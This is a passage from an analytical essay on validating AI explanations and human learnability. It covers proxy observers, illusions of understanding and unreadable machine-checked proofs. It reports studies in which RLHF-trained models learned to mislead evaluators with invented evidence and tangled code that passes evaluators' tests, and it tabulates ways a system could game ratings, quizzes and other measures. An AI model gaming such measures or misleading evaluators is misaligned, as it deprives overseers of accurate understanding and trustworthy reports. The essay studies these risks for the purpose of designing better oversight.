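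The results that matter for a proxy observer come from running Centaur by itself. If nobody has studied an artifact, there are no human answers to continue from, so the model has to generate the whole course of learning.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) raise a related worry about whether Centaur uses the content of a task. They removed the instructions from four experiments or replaced them with a command to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. It did best with the original instructions, so it did use them, but much of its success seems to come from patterns in the sequences of answers. A proxy that relies on such patterns might give similar learnability scores to a clear design and a confusing one.

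*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. This is a fair criticism of Centaur as a theory of mind, but a proxy observer only has to predict correctly. Namazova and colleagues also accept that a model nobody can interpret could still be a useful stand-in for participants.

The best evidence for Centaur comes from *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026). AI agents developed theories of how people choose between two products, using only Centaur's simulated choices as data. Over 25 rounds, the agents designed experiments to distinguish between two competing theories and rewrote whichever did worse. The better of the two final theories predicted the results of ten experiments with real people with a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two classic theories the agents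 had started from.

Jagadish and colleagues argue that this worked, despite Centaur's faults, because comparing two theories requires less accuracy than estimating behaviour. Some learnability rules should also require less accuracy. A filter that keeps the easier of two designs only needs to rank them correctly, but a system that subtracts a penalty for study time needs the actual hours. In the earlier example, design A was worth 10 and needed 40 hours of study, while design B was worth 8 and needed 5. With a penalty of 0.1 per hour, A scores 6 and B scores 7.5, so the system should choose B. If a proxy halved both estimates of study time, B would still rank as easier, but A would score 8 and B 7.75, so the system would choose A.

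The product task was also close to experiments in Centaur's training data. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants for experiments further from that data, and an open-ended system would keep moving further from it.

### Language models as students

A general language model told to act like a student is the easiest proxy to build. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, warn that fluent conversation can hide unrealistic mistakes and learning. They want developers to specify what the simulated student knows, how its errors arise and how teaching changes it.

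Without guidance, language models don't make the same mistakes as students. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 produced an implausible mixture of bugs until researchers gave it a list of common bugs and their frequencies. This is a reasonable fix for programming courses, where teachers have seen the same bugs for years, but nobody could write such a list for a new kind of control rule. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that simulated students also dropped their misconceptions at any sign of correction and worked out the answer from the model's own knowledge. Learnability scores based on such students would be too high for almost every explanation.

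Giving a model records of real learners helps only a little. In *From Learner Behavior to Reusable Skills for Effective and Efficient Learner Simulation* (2026), the best method predicted learners' outcomes with 63.4% accuracy, barely above the 62.6% of a conventional statistical predictor. It scored 40.1 for reproducing learners' final answers, while a model that only read each learner's full history scored 29.0.

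Language models also remember too much. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine language models on ten memory tasks. People could repeat about 7 digits on average, while every model managed 20. Telling the models to imitate a person with a limited memory mostly made little difference, and newer models were no better at it than older ones. Making a model summarise the material in four short notes and answer from those alone worked better.

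Even then, the models forgot different things. When people get a digit wrong, they also get the next one wrong 71% of the time. For models with four notes, the figure was 94%, because they tended to cut off the end of a sequence. For models told to imitate a limited memory, it was 56%, because they tended to change a digit or two in the middle.

The same team ran a small test that resembles a proxy observer's task. They wrote four versions of each of ten invented biographies, some with simpler language, repeated facts or distracting details, and asked 100 people questions after the text had disappeared. Ordinary frontier models predicted that readers would answer everything correctly. The best simulator, a small model with the four-note memory, picked the text that people remembered better in fewer than 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be enough to slightly improve a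 large collection of lessons, but a developer couldn't rely on it to accept or reject a particular design.

Learning speed is harder to judge, because a language model may already know the subject. Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan (2025), in *TutorGym*, tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5, on the same tutoring software that 192 students had used. The models' prompts included earlier problems and feedback, and their error rates fell much as the students' did. But the researchers doubt that the models were learning mathematics, because their training data already contained more of it than any person sees in a lifetime. The feedback probably just showed the models where and in what order to enter their answers. The similar curves are therefore weak evidence that a model would learn as quickly as people when an idea is new to both.

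### What people find interesting

A developer could train a model to predict people's interest instead of their learning, using data on what they choose to look at or say they like, which are much easier to collect. Such a model can help the developer choose which loss to use, but the developer still has to test whether that loss falls with study. For example, an engineer's predictions might improve a lot after studying a dull table of line capacities but not after an hour engrossed in a dramatic animation of a blackout.

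Tang and colleagues let people play randomly chosen versions of Maia online. Players asked for a rematch, a sign of interest, 41.2% of the time against Maia-2 and 40.3% against the original. This suggests that people enjoyed Maia-2 at least as much, but not that they learned more from it.

Language models may also misjudge what people like. The models in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) rated feedback that was highly detailed or full of symbols higher than actual learners did. Learners' own impressions aren't a reliable measure of how much they learn either. In the fractions experiment, students who practised in blocks got more answers right during the lesson but fewer in the final test.

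With a million designs and only a few engineers to study them, a model of what people find interesting could pick out the designs worth their attention, and a model of learnability could predict whether the engineers would learn from them.

### Material that nobody has studied

The main difficulty with all these proxies is that researchers fit and test them on familiar material, while an open-ended system would apply them to things no person has seen. Researchers had human results for the fractions, chess games and slot machines in these experiments, but they would have none for a new type of power grid. The gap should also widen over time, because the system keeps producing artifacts that are harder to predict from earlier ones.

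If a proxy accepts a design that people can't learn, the engineers will discover the mistake when they try to study it. But nobody will study the designs it rejects, so the mistake of rejecting a learnable one will stay hidden. The proxy could therefore look very accurate while discarding many of the system's best ideas. To detect this, the developer also has to have people try to learn a random sample of the rejected designs.

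The proxy's own knowledge can make it overestimate how easily people will learn an idea. If a developer builds the proxy from the same language model as the system, an idea that is easy for the system may also be easy for the proxy, and both may know far more than the engineers. The student program that Schut and colleagues used to select chess concepts carried a similar risk.

Developers could look for warning signs, for instance by running several proxies built in different ways. If a simulated learner like MacLellan's and a language model with a limited memory disagree about a design, people should examine it. Agreement would be less informative, because all the proxies might lack the same human background knowledge. (A system that trains against a proxy may also learn to exploit its errors, which is a separate problem.)

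### A test that would count

A convincing validation would use the proxy to predict how well people will learn new machine discoveries, then test people on those discoveries. CoAX comes fairly close because its participants had to learn how an AI model made decisions, but the researchers fitted CoAX to the participants' answers instead of predicting them in advance.

The researchers would begin with perhaps 20 discoveries, such as chess concepts, mathematical constructions or control rules, all newer than the proxy's training data and including some that the proxy rates as unlearnable. Before anyone studied the material, the researchers would use the proxy to forecast how much people with a given background would improve after one hour and after five, and would publish those forecasts.

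They would then assign people at random either to study a discovery or to spend the same time on other material from the same field. The second group would show how much people improve just by practising. Everyone would take a test on new cases, including some where a small change makes the usual answer wrong, and another test a month later to measure forgetting.

Such a study would need far more than four grandmasters. If individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two groups of 50 has a standard error of 4 points, small enough to detect a gain of 10 points. With two groups of four, the standard error would be 14 points. Testing 20 discoveries with 100 people each would take 2,000 participants, which is expensive but far cheaper than asking people about a million designs.

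The proxy should also have to beat a simple alternative, such as predicting the same average gain for everything. Here is an invented result for four discoveries, in percentage points:

| Discovery | Actual gain | Proxy's forecast | Same forecast for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 22 | 10 |
| 4 | 18 | 25 | 10 |
| Average error | | 7.5 | 6 |

This proxy ranks the discoveries correctly, so a developer could use it to choose between them. But its forecasts are less accurate than the single guess, so nobody should use it to set a limit on study hours or to certify that engineers are keeping up.

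Even a proxy that accurately predicted how people learned this year's control rules might fail on next year's. The developer would have to repeat the test with the newest artifacts and stop relying on the proxy if its errors grew too large.

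## Whether training for understandable output gives understanding or only the feeling of it

Even an accurate proxy observer can become inaccurate once a system trains against its scores. An explanation may score well because it helps people understand or because it makes them feel that they do, and training favours whichever is easier to produce. Replacing the proxy with real people doesn't remove the problem if they only rate the explanations.

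Suppose the grid engineers rate each explanation for clarity from 1 to 10, and the developer rewards the system for high ratings. The engineers also take a test on new cases, but the developer doesn't use the results in training. Here are two explanations of the same control rule, with invented scores:

| Explanation | Clarity rating | Gain on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the rule and three situations in which it fails | 6 | 20 points |
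| Describes the rule smoothly and leaves out the exceptions | 9 | 4 points |

Training pushes the system towards the smoother explanation, which is easier to read because it omits what the engineers most need to know. The engineers honestly rate this explanation as easier to read, and the system needn't intend to mislead anyone.

Training a system to maximise ratings can raise them without helping the engineers learn any more than before, even if ratings were a good guide when training began. They may have been, since clearer explanations often teach more. But suppose a rating is the sum of how much an explanation teaches and how polished it is, and that a day of training can add either 1 point of teaching or 3 points of polish. Maximising the rating would then mean spending every day on polish.

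### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often can't tell how well they understand something until they try to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
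2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated themselves lower after writing the explanations than before. The difference was about half a standard deviation in two of the original studies, which would put the average later rating at roughly the 31st percentile of the earlier ones. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. The usual explanation is that they recognise in general what causes what and mistake this for knowing the details.

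Expertise doesn't reliably keep people from overestimating their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as how Wi-Fi works. Grid engineers might therefore be most overconfident about the rules they are supposed to oversee.

Machine explanations could strengthen the illusion in several ways. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. People also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by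 Mechanistic Framing*, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how short-range radio waves carry sound. An engineer who can apply a control rule might likewise feel they understand it.

A developer could ask engineers to write out how a rule works before they rate its explanation, which would probably make the ratings more realistic. Engineers might not need to do this for every rule, because Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining one phenomenon can expose the illusion of understanding an unrelated one. But that result suggests that part of the drop in ratings is a general loss of confidence, so a lower rating doesn't show which rules an engineer has misunderstood.

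### The warning about science

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett think AI could create illusions of understanding across whole fields of research. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they warn of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". They worry that scientists will trust AI tools as partners because the tools seem to overcome human limits on time, attention and objectivity, though they don't oppose all use of AI in research.

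In addition to the illusion of explanatory depth, they describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit AI tools. In an illusion of objectivity, scientists believe that a tool has no point of view or represents every point of view, when it reflects its training data and developers. The grid engineers could have both illusions. They might assume that the system had searched every way to cut costs when it had searched only changes to the control rules, and that its standard for a good rule was neutral when the developer had chosen what to measure.

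Messeri and Crockett argue that more sophisticated models won't cure these illusions, because they come from how people place their trust, and that more humanlike tools may make them worse. This is plausible, but their article doesn't measure how much scientists understand with and without AI. A better model could also help by telling people what they still don't understand. It would be more likely to learn this if its developer rewarded such warnings even when they made an explanation less satisfying.

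In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete, but questions whether scientists therefore generally suffer from illusions. Scientists who treat every explanation as provisional know that it has gaps. Heck recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data, and formal models, which make vague claims precise enough to be proven wrong. Before running a rule, the engineers could similarly write down what they expect it to do.

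### Wrong answers that people approved

There is some experimental evidence for this risk. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of the model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the developer trains the original model to get high scores from the second. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing, even if nobody intends it, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

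The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 experienced readers hired as evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether the program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

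For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on judgments about this kind of question and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a model to imitate them. People in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other.

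| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments on this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Readers approved of the trained models' outputs more often in all three cases, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more than half the time.

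After training for approval, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. One cited made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator gave them as a reason for agreeing. The models' programs also became more acceptable to evaluators, even though they were harder to read. The programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the official tests. The one written after training passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

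The evidence that the flawed reward caused this is fairly good. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The evaluators also didn't try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the model trained with the flawed reward. The programming result is the least certain, because it depends on ten students and barely reached statistical significance. The time limits also matter, since an evaluator with an hour might have found the invented evidence.

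Wen and colleagues tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, but it did little better than guessing on the models in their experiment. A similar probe had been almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

These models had only 7 billion parameters. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but its mistakes could be harder to spot. The experiment measured whether people could judge single outputs, not whether they learned from a series of them.

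### Rewarding persuasion alone

The prover-verifier game was designed to prevent this problem by combining a reward for convincing the verifier with a reward for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version in which the prover had no helpful or sneaky role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. They trained this prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, then retrained the verifier on those solutions and started another round, as in the original game.

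The verifiers generally became harder to fool over the rounds. With some medium-sized ones, the prover's accuracy eventually held up through 8,000 training steps without collapsing. This suggests that repeated attack and repair can make a proxy observer more robust, but the repairs require known correct answers, which an open-ended system often can't supply.

People's accuracy in judging the solutions did not change significantly from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this human test was a pilot with design flaws, so it can't rule out a benefit. Still, a verifier's ability to reject convincing but wrong solutions is weak evidence that people can follow the solutions it accepts.

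### Explanations with high ratings that didn't teach

In 2025, Ai and colleagues tested explanations from newer models, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They generated many explanations, had three language models rate them, and picked from the top quarter after checking for errors. They didn't train the models on ratings, so the explanations were optimized less strongly for high ratings than they would have been with training.

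The explanations taught a strategy for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. A good first test splits the possible faults as evenly as possible. If a test leaves a fraction p of the possibilities on one side, the expected information from it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

In each of 15 problems, participants chose which test to run first, and the researchers scored the choice by how much information it would give. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit, while one that separates a single fault from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits. Five problems involved circuits. The other ten called for the same strategy, but involved blocked water pipes or finding a number in an ordered list, to test whether people could transfer what they had learned.

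The analysis covered 144 people. Forty studied alone with feedback, 62 also received the model-written explanations, and 42 received short explanations by experts. There was no significant difference between the groups on any of the three kinds of problem. By Michie's criterion, the models had failed to teach. (Groups of 40 and 62 would often miss a benefit smaller than about half a standard deviation, so the explanations may have helped a little.)

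Among the 56 people who did best on their first problem, the experts' explanations beat self-study on circuits by about one standard deviation, while the model-written ones made no significant difference. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, and it depends on small subgroups, but it fits their suggestion that the models' explanations were too long and elaborate for the task.

The language-model judges also preferred model-written explanations to hand-made ones that had taught people about a game and a sorting method in earlier studies. They penalised the hand-made explanations for lacking depth and context, which the learners evidently didn't need. A developer who used these judges as proxy observers would have discarded explanations that worked.

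Those earlier studies had found that machine explanations can harm as well as help. According to Ai and colleagues, an explanation is counterproductive when understanding it takes more mental effort than solving the problem unaided. If an engineer could work out a simple rule in ten minutes, a thorough explanation that takes half an hour to understand might leave them worse off. An equally long explanation could be valuable for a rule that would take a week to work out. A reward for depth or detail does not account for this difference.

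### Small errors in convincing explanations

Even a short explanation may misrepresent what the system did. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in a study of 200 people recruited online. Each participant saw a series of jagged lines and predicted which of two labels an AI would give each one. The label depended on whether a particular stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. The lines also had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a coloured highlight to find the right stretch.

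The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew exactly where each highlight should go. One group saw the highlights in the right place. For the others, the researchers shifted the highlights sideways to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch, without changing their appearance. Everyone made 20 predictions with feedback and another 20 without.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy without feedback | People who described the rule correctly |
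|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

During the trials with feedback, only the group with fully correct highlights rose clearly above the 50% expected from guessing, and it did so by the seventh trial. The 85% group did better than guessing in the later trials, but the results were inconclusive on whether it did worse than the 100% group. At 70% overlap, the highlight was off by only 9 points on a 200-point line, but most of the benefit was gone.

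Participants' confidence fell much less than their accuracy. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% of the 70% group and 37% of the 55% group, although nobody in the latter two groups got more than three-quarters of the predictions right. Self-ratings were weakly to moderately correlated with accuracy when the highlights were fully correct and mostly unrelated to it otherwise, so they were least informative when a developer would most need a warning that the explanations were wrong.

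Accurate prediction didn't guarantee understanding either. In the 100% group, 23 people got at least 80% of the later predictions right, but only 12 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong rule and two described none. Some may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, since the lines were abstract and the answers were short. Baer and colleagues had no group without highlights, so they can't tell whether the misplaced highlights were useless or misleading.

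### Help that people still need afterwards

Explanations can improve both performance and confidence. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people videos of a software agent failing to make coffee in a simple game world. In each of four scenarios, something in the world had changed, such as an ingredient being moved out of reach. Participants had to pick the cause from 16 options, each pairing an object with a change to it. One group also saw generated pictures of how the world would have had to look for the agent to act correctly.

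People with the pictures identified the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. They also reported more satisfaction and less mental effort, and took no longer. This is a good counterexample to the idea that satisfying explanations usually add no understanding. Their trust in the agent also rose, although they had watched it fail in every scenario, so even a useful explanation can make people trust a system for the wrong reasons.

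However, the pictures were still on the screen when people answered, so the experiment shows that people could diagnose failures with help, but not that they learned to diagnose new ones alone. The highlights in Baer and colleagues' study also stayed visible throughout.

Researchers have to test people without an AI's help to find out whether it taught them anything. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and others in which people classified buildings by architectural style with an AI that explained its answers in words. Incorrect explanations made people perform worse both with the AI and on their own afterwards. Good performance with help doesn't guarantee later skill. In the earlier experiment on copying an algorithm's strategy, people improved only temporarily.

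A fair trial would record at least three scores for each engineer. Suppose an engineer predicts the effects of new rules correctly 40% of the time before any help, 75% with the system's explanations on screen, and 43% a month later without them. The explanations raise the engineer's score by 35 percentage points while they are available, but the lasting gain is only 3 points. The trial would also need a self-taught group, as Michie's criterion requires.

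If the explanations are always available and correct, the 35 points may be enough for everyday work. But for oversight, engineers need their own understanding to notice when an explanation is wrong.

### How a system could cheat each measure

Any measure of understanding can be gamed if a developer uses it as a reward, but some are harder to game than others.

| Measure | What people do | How a system could raise the score without more understanding |
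|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Say how well they understand | Write fluently and leave out difficulties |
| Quiz | Answer questions about the explanation | Teach the expected answers |
| Forward simulation | Predict the system's output on new cases | Teach a shortcut, or make its outputs more repetitive |
| Transfer | Solve new kinds of problem with the same idea | Choose ideas that are easy to transfer but unimportant |
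| Delayed test | Answer after days or weeks without help | Drill people on a memorable rule, true or not |

A self-rating is the easiest to game because it depends entirely on how people feel. A quiz requires correct answers, but the system may learn what the quiz covers and teach only that. Forward simulation is harder to game if someone other than the system picks the cases. But the system can still raise its score by making its output easier to predict, for example by releasing the same control rule every week.

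Transfer problems make shortcuts less useful. An engineer who has memorised "the system cuts power to the harbour first" can predict the usual output but can't apply the idea to a city with no harbour. The problems have to be new to the system as well as the engineer, because a system that also writes the problems can fit its lessons to them.

A delayed test shows whether people's knowledge lasts, but not whether they understand the material or have only memorized it. If engineers take the same quiz a month later, a good score may only show that they remember the answers. Delayed tests therefore work best with transfer problems that people haven't seen before.

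### Testing people a month later

A defender of learnability constraints could reply that these objections apply only to bad measurements. The developer should count an artifact as learnable only if people can solve new problems with it a month later, without help, and do better than people who studied alone. If they can, it makes little sense to call their understanding an illusion.

This reply is strong because polished writing might make people feel confident when they read it, but it won't help them solve an unfamiliar problem a month later. Deceptive explanations would also be riskier for the system, because a false principle should eventually lead people to wrong answers if the test includes cases where the principle fails.

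The test can still miss rare cases. Suppose a control rule is dangerous in one situation in 1,000, and the system's explanation is accurate about all the others. A test of 20 random situations has only about a 2% chance of including a dangerous one. Engineers could get a perfect score and not know about the danger, just as Go professionals missed KataGo's weakness.

The greater difficulty is the time testing takes. The grid system produces 52 sets of rules a year. If it had to wait a month for test results before building on each set, a single line of improvements could advance only about 12 steps a year. The city could test several lines in parallel, but that would need more engineers and wouldn't make any one line advance faster.

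Delayed tests are even less practical as a direct reward in training. At one step a month, the 8,000 training steps that Kirchner and colleagues used in some experiments would take 667 years. Developers will therefore have to train on something faster, such as ratings, quizzes or a proxy observer, and the system can learn to exploit whichever they choose.

Developers could instead train the system on the fast measure and use delayed tests on a random sample of its artifacts as an audit. If the average clarity rating rose from 6 to 9 over a year but the gain on delayed tests stayed at 10 points, they would know that the ratings had stopped tracking what people learned, and could stop training on them.

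The audit works only if the developer keeps its results out of the training reward. A developer who tries 50 versions of the training method and keeps the one that does best on the delayed tests is also selecting for those tests, though far more weakly than training would. Some versions will do well by luck or because they suit that set of questions. The developer then needs new questions and new engineers to find out whether the chosen version teaches better.

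## Computer-checked proofs that nobody has read in full

Anyone testing whether people understand a proof usually has to understand it first. In 2026, AI systems produced important proofs that computers had checked step by step but that nobody could explain from beginning to end. The mathematician who released the most famous of these proofs could not fully explain it either.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a summer in which AI models seemed to prove decades-old conjectures every week. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth fluid flow always stays smooth under the standard equations of motion. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each since 2000. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*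 (2026) notes that OpenAI released 377 more results in October, most of them from a single prompt. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum settles on a definite number only when s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

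Alpöge released the proof only as code for the proof assistant Lean, with no paper. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and almost no comments. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Claude had also drafted a prose version, which Alpöge judged unreadable and did not release. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, apparently as a joke. The news site Futurism later reported about 60,000 pages.

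### What the Lean community certified

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, announced that they had full confidence in the proof. Their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), follows four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the proof appeared:

1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean?
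2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a different one with the same name?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker?

The formal statement takes one line:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = ½.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, sixteen months before anyone had a proof. Alpöge and Claude therefore couldn't have shaped the statement to suit their argument, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it.

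Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which reports that the 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte. This matters because a proof could, by design or by mistake, redefine the zeta function somewhere in 17 million lines and then prove something trivial about it. To rule that out, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.

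Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. One took 28 minutes on a large computer and another took just over three. Some older versions couldn't process the file because it used a construction they didn't support, but no checker found an error.

The worry about bugs was reasonable because, as Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026), AI models had become very good at finding them that year. He hadn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug unless somebody asked it to, but he still wrote a new checker, con-leche. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

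All this showed that the hypothesis is true, but not why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### Readable proofs and Lean-only proofs

Alpöge released two other results on the same day, both written with colleagues and a lot of help from AI. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked all three results by how "digested" they were.

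| Result | Written argument | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| A fluid without friction can break down in finite time | Human-readable paper | Yes |
| A fluid with friction can too, with no outside force | Readable, with a clear strategy, but not yet properly written up | Yes |
| The generalised Riemann hypothesis | None | Yes |

Tao could state the strategy of the second proof in a sentence: use a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. He could give only a first impression of the Riemann proof, which was that it used much of modern number theory. OpenAI's December work on four-dimensional spheres also came with papers as well as Lean code.

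A person who understands a proof can explain its ideas in conversation. After an earlier result on fluids in September, Tao (2026) wrote that one of its authors, Tristan Buckmaster, had explained some of the key ideas to him by phone. Buckmaster and his coauthors had built a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples, which the slower parts of the flow amplify until the ripples dominate. Nobody could have explained the whole Riemann proof like this when it came out. Alpöge knew the ideas that started it, but wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end.

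Releasing a paper doesn't guarantee that people will understand what the computer checked. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement didn't match the written one. A reader might have believed that a computer had confirmed the written proof, when it had confirmed a different argument.

Being readable doesn't make a proof correct either. On the day Alpöge released a proof that mathematicians couldn't read but could soon trust, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

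### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

Some critics think a proof nobody can follow isn't a proof in the full sense. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proving a theorem used to require grasping the ideas that make it true, and that other mathematicians could then take up those ideas. "Intelligibility and shareability have been needed for proofs to fulfill their function," they write. They also value proof because it gives people a reason to believe a result without taking anyone's word for it, since a reader can in principle check the argument alone.

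De Toffoli and Duede's point about trust is less convincing than their point about ideas. Anyone whose computer has about 50 GB of memory can run con-leche on the Riemann proof in a few minutes. They have to trust the program and the computer, but not Alpöge, Anthropic or a referee. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often rely on work in fields they don't know well. But the run ends with the word "accepted", which gives the person no ideas to use on another problem.

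David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, had made the point about ideas in April, before any of these results. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a line from the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." One of Bessis's best theorems was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it simple to state. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book by other people. In his view, mathematicians reward theorems and undervalue definitions and explanations, so a machine that produces theorems could damage the profession without replacing its most important work.

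He also describes how announcing a result early can leave it unexplained. He once announced a theorem in a remark on a conference slide and never wrote out the proof, hoping a younger mathematician would. Nobody had a reason to, because he had already claimed the result. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) expressed a similar fear about the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. In his view, the problem matters less for its practical uses than for the new mathematics that people develop while working on it, and an AI-generated solution might keep it from leading to further advances.

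Tao's remedy is to change what mathematicians reward. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao called for less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on "proof digestion", which includes exposition and refereeing. He thinks the most valuable stage comes when a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Others welcome the results and expect explanations to follow. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification by saying they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments soon and intends to write the proof up properly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, thinks distilling the ideas will take years.

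The mathematician Najib Idrissi takes a position between the critics and the enthusiasts that seems to me the most reasonable one available.

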